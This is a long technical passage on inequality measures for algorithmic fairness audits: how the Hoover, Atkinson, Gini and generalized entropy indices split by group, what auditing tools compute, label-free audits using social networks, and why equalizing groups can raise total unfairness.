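The Hoover index is the share of total income that would have to be redistributed to make all incomes equal. It equals the sum of the absolute deviations from the mean, divided by 2nμ. It is popular because it is easy to explain, but it fails additive decomposability in much the same way as the Gini coefficient.

Let group A be (2, 2, 8, 8) and let group B be four people with 11 each. A's mean is 5 and the overall mean is 8. The deviations from 8 are 6, 6, 0 and 0 in A and 3 for each member of B, which add up to 24. Dividing by 2 × 8 × 8 = 128 gives an overall Hoover index of 0.1875. If A changes to (1, 3, 7, 9), its size, mean and own Hoover index of 0.3 stay the same. But the deviations from 8 now add up to 26, and the overall index rises to 0.203.

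The formula depends on which side of the mean each person is on, and A's mean differs from the overall mean. The changes from 8 to 7 and from 8 to 9 cancel relative to A's mean of 5, but both move away from the overall mean of 8.

In the first case, giving everyone in A, (2, 2, 8, 8), the group's mean of 5 leaves the overall Hoover index at 0.1875. The index doesn't fall because nobody in A has more than the overall mean, and the deviations in A are now 3 each. The within-group component is therefore zero, although A has a Hoover index of 0.3. In general, a transfer between two people on the same side of the mean leaves the Hoover index unchanged, so the index meets only the weak version of the transfer principle.

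### The variance of logarithms

The variance of logarithms splits exactly around geometric means, but with arithmetic means it is not even aggregative.

The variance of logarithms for a combined population depends on each group's geometric mean, which the group's arithmetic mean does not determine. Suppose group A is either (17, 17, 136) or (10, 80, 80). Both lists add up to 170. In the first, one person has eight times as much as each of the other two, and in the second, two people have eight times as much as the third, so the variance of logarithms is 0.961 for both. The geometric mean, however, is 34 for the first list and 40 for the second. If group B is three people with 10 each, the variance of logarithms for all six people is 0.855 with the first list and 0.961 with the second.

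The within-group component of the variance of logarithms can be negative because the measure violates the transfer principle. In the earlier example, a transfer between the two richest of ten people left them with 25 each and raised the variance of logarithms by 0.013. If an analyst treats those two as a group, smoothing has the same effect as the transfer, so the within-group component is −0.013.

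### The Atkinson index

The measures that are aggregative but not additive are easier to repair. Anthony Atkinson's 1970 index expresses inequality as a waste of income. With an aversion parameter ε, which is larger for people who dislike inequality more, the index is

A(ε) = 1 − M/μ

Here M is the income that, if everyone had it, would produce the same social welfare as the actual distribution. M equals the average of the incomes' (1 − ε)th powers, raised to the power 1/(1 − ε). At ε = 1, M is the geometric mean.

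For the groups (1, 4) and (4, 16), the geometric means are 2 and 8 and the arithmetic means are 2.5 and 10, so the Atkinson index with ε = 1 is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 within each group. Replacing each person's value with their group's arithmetic mean gives (2.5, 2.5, 10, 10), which has a geometric mean of 5 and an arithmetic mean of 6.25, so the between-group index is also 0.2. The index for all four people is 1 − 4/6.25 = 0.36, which is less than the 0.4 obtained by adding the within-group and between-group values.

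The parts do not add because they multiply. Inequality inside the groups leaves 80% of income as effective welfare, and inequality between them leaves 80% of that, so 64% remains in total. In general, for ε = 1,

1 − total = (1 − within) × (1 − between)

where 1 − within is the geometric average of the groups' own values of 1 − A, weighted by population share. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The negative logarithm of 1 − A is the mean log deviation, which is 0.446 for the four people and splits into 0.223 within groups and 0.223 between them.

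The same works for other values of ε. With α = 1 − ε, the average of (b/μ)^α is both (1 − A)^α and 1 + α(α−1) GE(α), so

GE(α) = [(1 − A)^α − 1]/(α(α−1))

Each Atkinson index is therefore an increasing function of one generalized entropy index, which is why it is subgroup consistent.

The correspondence covers only the generalized entropy indices with α below 1, because aversion to inequality means that ε is positive. No Atkinson index corresponds to the Theil index, GE(1), or to GE(2). If an auditor set ε = −1 to match α = 2, the Atkinson index would be zero or negative for every distribution.

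The error from treating an Atkinson index as additive is often small. For C1 with ε = 0.5, the total is 0.2206 and the between-group component is 0.0127, so the within-group component is 0.2079. Equalizing group 2 alone lowers the index by 0.1178, and equalizing group 3 alone lowers it by 0.0841. These reductions add up to 0.2019, which leaves only 0.0060 of the within-group component unattributed to either group. The error grows with inequality, since at ε = 1 it is the product of the within-group and between-group parts.

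An auditor can avoid the error by converting to the generalized entropy index, adding the parts, and converting the total back. However, the parts can't be interpreted the way the original index can. An Atkinson index of 0.36 means that society could reach the same welfare with 64% of its income if it shared that income equally. The corresponding mean log deviation, 0.446, has no such simple interpretation.

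Like the generalized entropy index, the Atkinson index has trouble with zero benefits. At ε = 1 or above, a single benefit of zero makes the index exactly 1, its maximum. Under the usual benefit rule, an algorithm that wrongly refuses one creditworthy applicant in a million would therefore score the same as one that wrongly refuses half of them. The problem is easier to notice with GE(α) at zero or negative α, because the index is then infinite. At ε = 0.5 the Atkinson index avoids the problem, and its value is 0.221 for C1 and 0.321 for C2.

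### The coefficient of variation

For the groups (1, 4) and (4, 16), the coefficient of variation is 0.6 in each group and 0.6 for the smoothed distribution, and 0.922 for all four people. Its square is twice GE(2), so the squares of the parts add up exactly:

0.922² = 0.6² + 0.700²

The 0.700 is the square root of the weighted sum of the groups' squared coefficients of variation, with the weights p × r² of GE(2). The total is the square root of the sum of the squared parts, so it is less than the sum of the parts unless one of them is zero.

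Subtracting an average of the groups' coefficients of variation from the total coefficient can give a meaningless between-group remainder. Komarova gives an example with three people whose incomes are $0, $46,500 and $43,500. The first two form a group with a mean of $23,250, so the third person's income is 87% higher than the group's mean. Komarova uses the standard deviation that divides by n − 1 and weights the pair's coefficient by the pair's share of the population. The total coefficient is 0.867 and the pair's weighted coefficient is 0.943, so the between-group remainder is −0.075. If some of the second person's income goes to the third, the remainder can fall further while the gap between the group means widens.

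Komarova finds a similar problem with population weights for the Gini coefficient. Suppose three people have income shares of 0, 1/2 and 1/2, and the first two form one group. The third person has twice the mean income of the pair, but the between-group remainder is zero. The error comes only from the weights, because the groups do not overlap and the product weights of the usual split give the correct between-group part of 0.167.

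An analyst can easily avoid these errors by squaring the coefficient of variation first. In general, no function of the Gini coefficient decomposes. If one did, the Gini coefficient would be aggregative, which it is not.

### Gaps and ratios between groups

Fairness audits often use simpler figures than any of these, such as the difference or ratio between two groups' acceptance rates. Economists have long used similar figures, and Fleurbaey and colleagues mention the ratio of means and the ratio of medians as simple measures of group differences. Under US hiring guidelines from 1978, agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

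Gaps and ratios of group means are not inequality measures in the sense of the axioms, because they are defined only for a given division into groups and depend only on the group means. When the means are equal, the gap is 0 and the ratio is 1, however unequal the individuals are. Under the usual benefit rule, C2 makes six mistakes and has a gap of 0, while C1 makes four and has a gap of 0.5 between groups 2 and 3.

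They can also move in the wrong direction after a transfer. If the person with 10 in group A = (2, 6, 10) gives 1 to a poorer person with 8 in group B = (8, 8), both end up with 9. Because A has the lower mean, the gap between the group means still grows, from 2 to 2.83. An auditor concerned only with the relative position of the two groups may find that correct, but the gap does not measure inequality among individuals.

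A gap is closely related to the between-group component. For two groups with population shares p and 1 − p and a gap of d between their mean benefits, the between-group component of GE(2) is

p(1 − p) d²/(2μ²)

The gap, the ratio and the component can therefore rank the same cases differently. Suppose the benefit is 1 for an accepted applicant and 0 for a refused one, and the two groups are the same size. Acceptance rates of 40% and 60% have a gap of 20 points and a ratio of 0.67, and the component is 0.02. Rates of 10% and 30% have the same gap, but the ratio is 0.33 and the component is 0.125. Unlike the gap and the ratio, the component also depends on the sizes of the groups.

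Ratios depend on which outcome the auditor counts as the benefit. If a bank accepts 98% of one group and 99% of another, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.99, which looks harmless, but the ratio of refusal rates is 2. The difference is one percentage point in both cases. Adding a constant to everyone's benefit also changes the ratio. The ratio of C1's lowest group mean to its highest is 0.6 under the usual rule and 0.78 under the shifted rule, which gives benefits of 1, 2 and 3.

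When the benefit is yes or no, a group's size and mean determine its list of zeros and ones, apart from the order. GE(2) for a group with acceptance rate m is therefore (1 − m)/(2m), and GE(2) for the whole population depends only on the overall acceptance rate. C1 and C2 both accept five people out of ten, so both have a GE(2) of 0.5 with this benefit. For C1, all of the inequality is within groups, because the groups have equal acceptance rates. For C2, 0.1 is between groups and 0.4 is within them.

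Under this rule an auditor who looks only at acceptance rates misses nothing about the distribution of benefits that the index would reveal.

The table shows how each measure behaves when groups have fixed sizes and arithmetic means. For the Atkinson index, ε is positive. Zero benefits are excluded wherever they would make a measure infinite or keep it at its maximum.

| Measure | Aggregative | Additively decomposable | Subgroup consistent | Transfer principle | Result of splitting it by group |
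|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized entropy, GE(α) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Exact, with weights p × r^α |
| Atkinson index | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Exact after conversion to GE(1 − ε) |
| Coefficient of variation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Exact after squaring |
| Gini coefficient | No | No | No | Yes | Overlap term, or a between-group part that depends on more than means |
| Hoover index | No | No | No | Weak version only | Within-group component can be zero for an unequal group |
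| Variance of logarithms | No | No | No | No | Within-group component can be negative; exact around geometric means |
| Gap or ratio of group means | Uses only the means | No | No | No | No within-group component |

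## What the property lets an auditor do

An auditor can use an exact split in several ways, each relying on a different step in the decomposition. Some of these uses need only part of additive decomposability, so other measures also work for them.

### Rebuilding the total from group reports

A bank's head office can calculate the inequality among all its applicants without seeing any individual records. The decomposition of GE(α) uses only each group's size, mean benefit and index, so each branch needs to send only three numbers.

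| Branch | Applicants | Mean benefit | GE(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.95 | 0.08172 |
| B | 400 | 1.10 | 0.07851 |

The overall mean is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 1.10 = 1.01. Branch A's weight is 0.6 × (0.95/1.01)² = 0.5308, and branch B's is 0.4 × (1.10/1.01)² = 0.4745. The within-group component is 0.5308 × 0.08172 + 0.4745 × 0.07851 = 0.08063. The between-group component is half of (0.5308 + 0.4745 − 1), or 0.00265, so the total is 0.08328. The total is higher than either branch's own index, so averaging the two indices would understate it.

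Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues describe the same procedure for a census. Each town calculates its population and the mean and variance of its incomes. Each state combines its towns' figures into the same three figures for the state, and the country combines the states' figures. This worked even when nobody could move everyone's records to one place. The groups can also be periods of time, so a bank can combine monthly reports into an annual figure. If one branch corrects its data, the head office needs a new report only from that branch.

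If the bank publishes the three numbers for all applicants and for branch A, anyone can also calculate branch B's. B's index is the total index minus the between-group component and A's contribution, all divided by B's weight: (0.08328 − 0.00265 − 0.04338)/0.4745 = 0.0785. To keep one branch's figures private, the bank therefore has to withhold more than that branch's report.

Rebuilding the total requires only an aggregative measure, so the standard deviation and the Atkinson index allow it too. The Gini coefficient does not, except when benefits take only the values 0, 1 and 2. Each branch can then report how many applicants it wrongly refused and how many it wrongly accepted, and the head office can calculate any measure from those counts.

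An auditor can already work out the counts from the three numbers. The mean of b² is μ²(1 + 2 GE(2)), which is 1.05 for branch A. Half the difference between this and the mean benefit is 0.05, which is the share of applicants with a benefit of 2. So branch A wrongly accepted 30 people, and a mean of 0.95 then implies that it wrongly refused 60. Being able to rebuild the total matters more for benefits that can take many values, such as interest rates or the attention sellers get from a recommender system.

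### Attributing all of the unfairness

Because the total is a sum, an auditor can assign every part of it to a source. In the example, inequality inside branch A accounts for 52% of the total, inequality inside branch B for 45%, and the difference between the branch means for 3%. There is no remainder like the Gini coefficient's overlap term. The standard deviation cannot be used this way because it is not additive.

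An auditor can also predict how an improvement in one branch will affect the overall index. If branch A avoids ten of its wrongful refusals and ten of its undeserved acceptances, its mean benefit stays at 0.95 and its index falls from 0.08172 to 0.06325. Multiplying this fall by the branch's weight of 0.5308 gives the fall in the overall index, 0.0098. The prediction is the same however unequal benefits are in branch B, because the weights depend only on the branches' sizes and mean benefits.

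Attributing changes in the index to individual branches depends on the overall mean staying the same. If branch A instead corrects only 30 wrongful refusals, its mean rises to 1.00 and the overall mean rises to 1.04. Branch B's contribution then drops from 0.03725 to 0.03513, although B has changed nothing, because its benefits are now lower relative to the overall mean. The new total still splits exactly, but the head office would be wrong to credit branch B with this drop. This would not happen with the variance, because its weights are population shares.

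### Splitting groups within groups

Because the decomposition also applies inside each group, an auditor can split a branch's index into within-sex and between-sex parts, then multiply each by the branch's weight to get its contribution to the overall index. The table breaks down the two branches' applicants.

| Branch | Sex | Applicants | Wrongly refused | Wrongly accepted | Mean benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
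| A | Men | 400 | 25 | 25 | 1.00 |
| A | Women | 200 | 35 | 5 | 0.85 |
| B | Men | 100 | 2 | 27 | 1.25 |
| B | Women | 300 | 18 | 33 | 1.05 |

An auditor who starts with the branches can split the total into inequality between branches, inequality between the sexes within each branch, and inequality within the four combinations of branch and sex. The auditor could equally start with sex and then split each sex by branch.

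| Component of GE(2) | Branch first | Sex first |
|---|---|---|
| Between the first set of groups | 0.00265 | 0.00078 |
| Between the second set, inside the first | 0.00294 | 0.00480 |
| Inside the four combinations | 0.07769 | 0.07769 |

Both columns add up to 0.08328, apart from rounding. The first two rows add up to 0.00559 in both columns, which is the between-group component for the four combinations. But the part due to sex is nearly four times as large when the auditor starts with the branches.

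The order of a nested split matters here because most of the women applied to branch B, where benefits are higher on average. Women's mean benefit is 0.15 lower than men's in branch A and 0.20 lower in branch B, but only 0.08 lower in the bank as a whole. Splitting by sex first measures the gap across the whole bank, while splitting by branch first measures the gap between men and women who applied to the same branch. An auditor who reports a nested split should therefore give the order and the reason for choosing it.

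With more detailed reports, the head office can also regroup the applicants. If each branch reports size, mean and GE(2) separately for men and women, the head office can calculate the index for all women across both branches, 0.0962, and for all men, 0.0705, which neither branch could do alone. It could not do this with only one set of figures per branch, so the bank has to decide in advance which groups it may want to compare.

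### Bounding every partition at once

The between-group and within-group components of GE(α) cannot be negative, so neither can exceed the total. Speicher and colleagues point out that a limit on the total therefore limits both components, whereas a limit on the between-group component alone allows within-group inequality to rise. A limit on the total limits both components for every partition of the population, including those for which the auditor has no data.

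The between-group component can't exceed total inequality, even if the measure isn't decomposable, as long as it satisfies the transfer principle. Replacing everyone's benefit with their group's mean is equivalent to transfers from people with more to people with less, which can only lower inequality under that principle. The Gini coefficient of the smoothed distribution therefore can't exceed the overall Gini coefficient. If the measure is decomposable, the inequality inside each group also can't exceed the total divided by the group's weight.

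These limits are often too loose to be useful. For two groups of equal size with a gap of d between their means, the between-group component of GE(2) is d²/(8μ²). From the bank's total of 0.08328, an auditor can therefore conclude only that the gap between any two halves of its applicants is at most 0.82, although the actual gap between men and women is 0.08. If wrongful refusals and undeserved acceptances are equally common, GE(2) is half the share of decisions that are mistakes. The auditor could then be sure of a gap of at most 0.1 between any two halves only if the algorithm made mistakes on no more than one applicant in 400.

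Small groups have even less protection. If a group makes up 5% of applicants and has the same mean benefit as everyone else, the limit allows it a GE(2) of up to 20 × 0.08328 = 1.67. Benefits of at most 2 with a mean of 1.01 can't produce a GE(2) above 0.49, so the limit doesn't constrain inequality within the group.

### Crossing two partitions

An auditor who knows several things about each person can get a tighter limit by dividing people by two or more attributes at once, as in the four combinations of branch and sex. Speicher and colleagues prove that crossing partitions in this way never lowers the between-group component.

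Let G be a partition by sex, and let a second partition divide people by race. The proof applies the decomposition to a smoothed distribution:

1. Give everyone the mean benefit of their combination of sex and race. The inequality of this list is, by definition, the between-group component of the crossed partition.
2. Split the list by sex. The mean for women is the same as before, because the means of the combinations, weighted by size, average to it. The same goes for men. So the between-group component of this list is the between-group component of G for the original benefits.
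3. The rest is a weighted sum of the inequality between the races inside each sex, which cannot be negative.

The crossed component therefore equals the component for sex plus a non-negative amount, which is zero only when the races have equal means within each sex. As with the limit on the total, any measure that meets the transfer principle gives a crossed component at least as large as the component for sex, because transfers turn the list in step 1 into the list smoothed by sex. Additive decomposability also gives the exact size of the increase.

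The increase can equal the total. Suppose an algorithm handles equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and accepts all the Black men and White women and nobody else. Let the benefit be 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal.

| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

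GE(2) for all applicants is 0.5. The between-group share, meaning the between-group component divided by the total, is 0 when applicants are grouped by sex alone or by race alone. It is 100% when they are grouped by both, because everyone of the same sex and race gets the same outcome. An auditor who checked sex and race separately would find equal acceptance rates both times.

An algorithm can satisfy a fairness condition for each group that an auditor checks while treating combinations of those groups very differently. Michael Kearns and colleagues called this "fairness gerrymandering" in 2017. Speicher and colleagues see the between-group component as a way to detect it, and suggest using finer and finer partitions to move from group fairness to individual fairness. When each person is a separate group, the between-group component equals total unfairness. Speicher and colleagues also cite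 Kearns and colleagues' finding that controlling unfairness between groups becomes computationally harder as the number of groups grows.

To measure unfairness, though not to correct it, an auditor needs only one calculation for many groupings. Any group defined by branch and sex is made up of some of the four combinations, so no partition into such groups can have a between-group component above 0.00559. There are 15 of these partitions, including odd ones such as branch A's men and branch B's women against everybody else. If such a partition splits the applicants into two halves, their mean benefits differ by at most 0.21, whereas the total alone gives a limit of 0.82.

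Speicher and colleagues tested the effect of crossing attributes using data on 5,786 criminal defendants. The news organization ProPublica had collected the data to study COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. Speicher and colleagues trained three types of classifier to predict whether a defendant would commit a crime within two years, and divided the defendants by sex, race, age and every combination of these. The between-group share generally grew with the number of groups. The classifiers were almost equally accurate, at 65% to 67%, and had similar total index values, from 0.134 to 0.151, but one of them, a random forest, had a much smaller between-group share than the others for some partitions, including the one by sex.

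Crossing raises the between-group share somewhat even if the groups are irrelevant. If an auditor assigned n people to k groups at random, the expected between-group share of GE(2) would be (k − 1)/(n − 1). This is about 1% for 18 groups among 1,736 people, roughly the size of each test set in the experiment. So a rise after crossing is evidence of gerrymandering only if it is clearly larger than chance would produce.

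### What auditing software calculates

IBM's toolkit AIF360 calculates the generalized entropy index from any list of benefits or from true and predicted labels. A separate function calculates the between-group component. Both use α = 2 by default. The between-group function groups people by all the protected attributes in the data unless the user chooses particular ones, and it can also compare one privileged group with everyone else. Merging the other groups in this way can never raise the component, by the same proof as for crossing, and it may hide differences between them. The within-group component is the total index minus the between-group component, provided that both use the same people, benefits and α.

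Amazon's SageMaker Clarify calculates only the total, with α set to 2. The function for the index in Clarify's open-source code (*src/smclarify/bias/metrics/common.py*) takes true labels, predicted labels and α, but no information about groups. It accepts other values of α except 0 and 1, so it can't calculate the mean log deviation or the Theil index. An auditor can still get both components by running the function once for each group and combining the results, as the head office did with the branch reports.

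According to AWS's *Clarify availability change*, Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on July 30, 2026, though existing customers can still use it. Amazon advises users to calculate the bias metrics with general-purpose Python libraries, which is easy for this index.

The financial company Fidelity also has a fairness library. Its *About Algorithmic Fairness* gives the index's formula for every α and lists the Theil index as a separate metric, but has no between-group component.

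### Audits without group labels

All of these calculations except the total require knowing each person's group. Auditors often don't know this, because the law forbids collecting it or people prefer not to give it. Liu, Do and colleagues (2023), in *Group fairness without demographics using social networks*, replace the partition with a measure of how similar any two people are. They take the similarity from a social network, relying on homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves.

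Dwork's definition of individual fairness also uses similarity between people, but in that definition similar people are equally deserving. Liu and colleagues assume that similar people probably belong to the same group, and they hold that good outcomes should not all go to people who are similar to one another.

The method places each person at a point in space, with connected people close together, and calculates each pair's similarity from the positions of their points. Each person's benefit then counts towards other people's averages in proportion to their similarity, instead of only towards a group's average.

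To see how this works, imagine that everyone has a circle. Person j belongs to person i's circle to the degree K_ij, and the degrees for each person j add up to 1 over all circles. Circle i then has a size k_i, the sum of K_ij over all j, and a mean benefit m_i, the average of the benefits b_j weighted by K_ij. Liu and colleagues prove that

GE(α) = Σ (k_i/n) (m_i/μ)^α GE_i(α) + between-circle component

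Here GE_i(α) is the weighted index inside circle i. The between-circle component is the index of the circle means, with each circle weighted by its size. This is the usual decomposition with groups replaced by circles, which can overlap.

The proof turns the overlapping circles into an ordinary partition. Suppose four people have benefits of 2, 2, 0 and 0, and the first two form one group and the last two another. Two people in the same group are three times as similar as two people in different groups, and each person is as similar to themselves as to the other member of their group. Each person then belongs to two circles with degree 3/8 and to the other two with degree 1/8. We can make eight copies of each person and put three in each circle where that person's degree is 3/8 and one in each of the other two. Each copy is then in exactly one circle, so the ordinary decomposition applies,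 and by replication invariance the copies have the same inequality as the original four people. The result extends to irrational similarities by continuity.

In this example, the circle means are 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the between-circle component at α = 2 is 0.125. The true between-group component is 0.5, which is the total because neither group has any internal inequality. The method therefore counts three quarters of the inequality as within-circle. Liu and colleagues show that, in general, for two equal-sized groups with similarity p within each group and q between them, the measured between-group component is the true one times ((p − q)/(p + q))².

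If people are equally similar to everyone in their own group and not at all similar to anyone else, every circle mean is a group mean and the method gives exactly the standard between-group component. The component equals the total if each person is similar only to themselves, and it is zero if everyone is equally similar to everyone else. The result therefore depends on how quickly similarity falls with distance in the network, much as the standard component depends on how finely the auditor divides people.

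People also form ties for reasons that have nothing to do with the groups of interest. Liu and colleagues bound the resulting error for two groups of equal size, when the algorithm accepts half of all people and the other attributes divide the population evenly. Let p be the strength of the similarity due to the group, let q be the strength due to everything else, and let G be the true between-group component of GE(2). (Their own formula uses the squared coefficient of variation, which is twice GE(2).) The measured component lies between

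G × (p/(p + q))² and G + (q/(p + q))² × (1/2 − G)

For acceptance rates of 40% and 60%, G is 0.02. If other attributes contribute a ninth as much similarity as the group, the measured value is between 0.016 and 0.025. If they contribute as much as the group, it can be between 0.005 and 0.14. The measured value reaches its upper limit when the other attributes exactly separate the people the algorithm accepts from those it refuses. In that case, it could be 0.125 even with no gap between the groups.

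Liu and colleagues tested the method on four networks whose true groups they knew. The last column is the assortativity, which is 1 if every tie connects two members of the same group and about 0 if ties ignore the groups.

| Network | Members | Groups | Assortativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US political blogs, 2004 | 1,222 | 2 political sides | 0.81 |
| Email at a European research institution | 339 | 8 departments | 0.72 |
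| Last.fm users in Asia | 2,785 | 9 countries | 0.90 |
| Deezer users in Europe | 1,090 | 2 genders | 0.02 |

In one experiment, a classifier at first gave the favourable label only to members of selected groups. Liu and colleagues then changed the fewest labels needed to bring every circle's mean up to a minimum level, keeping the number of favourable labels constant. This reduced the true inequality between groups from 0.85 to 0.04 on the blogs, where 32% of the labels changed, and from 2.45 to 0.09 on the email network, where 29% changed.

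In a second experiment, an algorithm chose who should receive a piece of information first, so that it would spread through the network and reach all groups. Choosing people to raise the lowest circle mean usually led to less inequality between the true groups than three other methods did. One of those methods first sorted people into communities based on their ties. It did badly on the blogs because it also found tiny, disconnected communities that the information was unlikely to reach.

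The third experiment tried to recommend each item equally to different groups of users. On Last.fm, the method did better than equalizing exposure across all individuals, worse than using the true groups, and about as well as sorting users into communities. On Deezer, it did no better than equalizing exposure across individuals and far worse than using the true genders. Deezer users make few connections, and those they make are almost unrelated to gender.

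The results on the other three networks are encouraging, but the conditions favoured the method. Liu and colleagues kept only groups with at least 100 members and, on three of the networks, only people with at least five ties. In the information experiment, they gave the space the number of dimensions that most reduced inequality between the true groups, although they report that other values gave similar results.

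The experiments also tested whether improving the measure reduces inequality between the true groups. An auditor needs the measure to estimate that inequality, which is more demanding. Liu and colleagues warn that the estimate may be poor, as with other methods that use substitutes for group labels.

An auditor without labels can't check the assortativity either, so they must judge from outside evidence whether the groups of interest shape the network. Liu and colleagues cite research on personal relationships that ranks race and ethnicity as the strongest source of homophily, followed roughly by age, religion, education, occupation and gender. The method should therefore be more reliable for audits by race than by gender, though the ranking varies between networks.

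## Equalizing groups can raise overall unfairness

Because the split is exact, closing the gap between the groups lowers total unfairness by the between-group component only if the within-group component stays the same. Changing an algorithm's decisions usually changes both components.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants, half in group A and half in group B. Its algorithm wrongly refuses 50 people in A and wrongly accepts 50 in B, so the mean benefits are 0.9 in A and 1.1 in B. GE(2) is 0.05, of which 0.005 is between the groups. If the bank corrects these 100 mistakes, the gap closes and GE(2) falls to zero. But the bank can also close the gap by making 100 new mistakes, accepting 50 undeserving people in A and refusing 50 deserving people in B. Both groups then have a mean benefit of 1, but GE(2) doubles to 0.10.

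An auditor who looks only at the gap can't tell these two repairs apart. *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (2018) explains that group metrics are averages, so a method that adjusts an algorithm's output can satisfy them by changing anyone's result. The paper proposes changing the results of people the algorithm has probably treated unfairly as individuals.

### The proposition and its proof

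Speicher and colleagues prove that minimizing total unfairness can conflict with minimizing its between-group component, even if the developer chooses as well as possible. Among the available classifiers that meet some accuracy requirement, let T be the one with the lowest total unfairness, with ties broken in favor of the smallest between-group component. Let G be any classifier in the same set with the smallest between-group component. If T and G have different between-group components, then G has both a higher within-group component and a higher total than T.

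The proof takes three steps:

1. No classifier has a smaller between-group component than G, and T's is different, so G's is strictly smaller than T's.
2. Suppose G's total were no higher than T's. Then G would tie with T for the lowest total and have a smaller between-group component, so the tie-breaking rule would not have picked T. G's total must therefore be higher.
3. The total is the sum of the two components. Since G has a higher total and a smaller between-group component, its within-group component must be higher, and by more than the total is.

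For example, suppose the developer can choose only between the classifiers C1 and C2 from the ten-person example and requires at least 40% accuracy, which both achieve. Choosing C2 over C1 lowers the between-group component from 0.025 to 0, but raises the within-group component from 0.175 to 0.3, so the total rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

The proof holds for any set of classifiers, because it doesn't depend on what the accuracy requirement is. (The paper states the requirement as a minimum on the classifier's loss. It should be a maximum, but this doesn't affect the proof.) The proof also depends little on additive decomposability. The second step works for any measure of total unfairness and any measure of the gap. Additive decomposability matters in the third step, where it ensures that there is no remainder.

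### What the proposition leaves open

The proposition sets no minimum on how much higher G's total is, so the difference could be negligible. It also doesn't establish how often T and G differ. If an available classifier makes no mistakes, it has both the lowest total and the smallest gap, so there is no conflict.

More importantly, the comparison is with T, and few developers start from T. They usually start from the most accurate classifier they can train, which may have a higher total than G. Under the usual benefit rule, GE(2) depends on only two numbers. Let e be the share of decisions that are mistakes, and let d be the share of people the algorithm accepts minus the share who deserve it. The mean benefit is 1 + d. Each benefit differs from 1 by 0 or 1, so the variance is e − d², and

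GE(2) = (e − d²)/(2(1 + d)²)

Suppose the most accurate classifier for the bank's 1,000 applicants wrongly refuses 50 people in group A and makes no other mistakes. Its GE(2) is 0.0263. A more lenient classifier accepts those 50 but also wrongly accepts 30 people in each group, so it makes 60 mistakes. It closes the gap between the groups, and its GE(2) is slightly lower, at 0.0251.

The proposition is therefore best read as describing the smallest increase in total unfairness that closing the gap requires. This increase is the difference between T's total and the lowest total among the classifiers with the smallest gap, and no better training method can avoid it.

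### The experiments on Adult and COMPAS

Speicher and colleagues tested how the components behave on two datasets. In the COMPAS data, the favourable label was a prediction of no new crime within two years. The Adult dataset covers 44,434 people in the US census, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Speicher and colleagues measured unfairness with GE(2) and averaged the results over ten random splits of each dataset into 70% for training and 30% for testing.

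First, they trained ordinary classifiers for accuracy and varied how many people each one refused. As a classifier refused more people, total unfairness rose steadily, while accuracy rose and then fell. For logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, total unfairness on COMPAS peaked near 0.6, and the between-group component, with groups defined by sex and race, peaked near 0.01.

The formula for GE(2) explains the first peak. About 55% of the defendants deserve the favourable label, so a classifier that gives it to no one has a GE(2) of 0.55/(2 × 0.45) = 0.61, however well it ranks people. A classifier that gives it to everyone has a GE(2) of only 0.059. By this index, calling every defendant low-risk is fairer than using any of the three classifiers trained for accuracy, whose totals were at least 0.134. Yet those classifiers are right about two times in three, compared with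 55% of the time for calling everyone low-risk.

Speicher and colleagues prove a more extreme case. Suppose an algorithm has no information that distinguishes people, and only 10% of them deserve acceptance. The classifier with the lowest GE(2) accepts everyone and is 10% accurate, while rejecting everyone is 90% accurate. So if total unfairness rises after a bank equalizes its groups, the reason may only be that the bank now accepts fewer people who don't deserve it.

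On Adult, the between-group component went up and down as the classifiers refused more people. It was positive even when the classifiers accepted everyone, because the groups differ in how many people deserve acceptance. The most accurate cut-off gave one of the lowest between-group components on Adult, but not on COMPAS.

Reducing unfairness between groups doesn't always raise the total. On COMPAS, the random forest had the lowest total unfairness and by far the smallest between-group share by sex. The support vector machine had the highest total. A developer who replaced it with the random forest would have reduced both between-group and total unfairness, but lost two percentage points of accuracy.

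Speicher and colleagues tested equalization directly on White and non-White defendants, using a method by Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues that aims to give groups equal false negative rates. A false negative rate is the share of deserving people whom the classifier refuses. The method limits the covariance between people's group and their distance on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Speicher and colleagues started the limit at the covariance of the unconstrained classifier and lowered it to zero in steps of 5%. As the between-group component fell, inequality among Whites rose almost steadily. Total inequality rose as the limit went from 80% to 60% of its original value, and at some settings it was higher than with no constraint.

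This result does not follow from Speicher and colleagues' proposition, although they present it as a consequence. They trained the classifiers for accuracy under a constraint, and neither the starting point nor the end point minimizes either quantity in the proposition. The experiment is separate evidence that a standard method can raise total unfairness, but it covers one method on one dataset, and total unfairness rose over only part of the range.

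For a yes-or-no benefit such as acceptance, GE(2) depends only on the overall acceptance rate, so equalizing groups changes it only if that rate changes. Suppose a bank accepts 40% of one group and 60% of another group of the same size, so that GE(2) is 0.5. If it accepts 50% of both, GE(2) stays at 0.5, because the between-group component falls from 0.02 to zero and the within-group component rises by 0.02. If it instead lowers the second group's rate to 40%, GE(2) rises to 0.75, and if it raises the first group's rate to 60%, GE(2) falls to 0.33.

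### Limiting overall unfairness instead

Jin and colleagues studied the opposite approach, limiting overall unfairness during training and examining the effect on groups. Their method searches for the most accurate classifier whose generalized entropy index is at most a chosen cap. The result may be a mixture of several classifiers, with one picked at random for each use. The method finds this mixture through a repeated game in which one player picks a classifier and the other sets a penalty for exceeding the cap.

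They prove that the mixture's training error is close to the lowest possible under the cap, and they bound how far its index can exceed the cap. With the settings in their experiments, the training error is within one percentage point of the best, and the index can exceed the cap by up to 0.05. The second guarantee is too loose to be useful, because with their benefits of 3, 8 and 13, an algorithm that wrongly refuses 10% of people and wrongly accepts another 10% has a Theil index of only 0.042. The method worked better than this in practice, since the index on the test data fell as they tightened the cap, though accuracy generally fell too.

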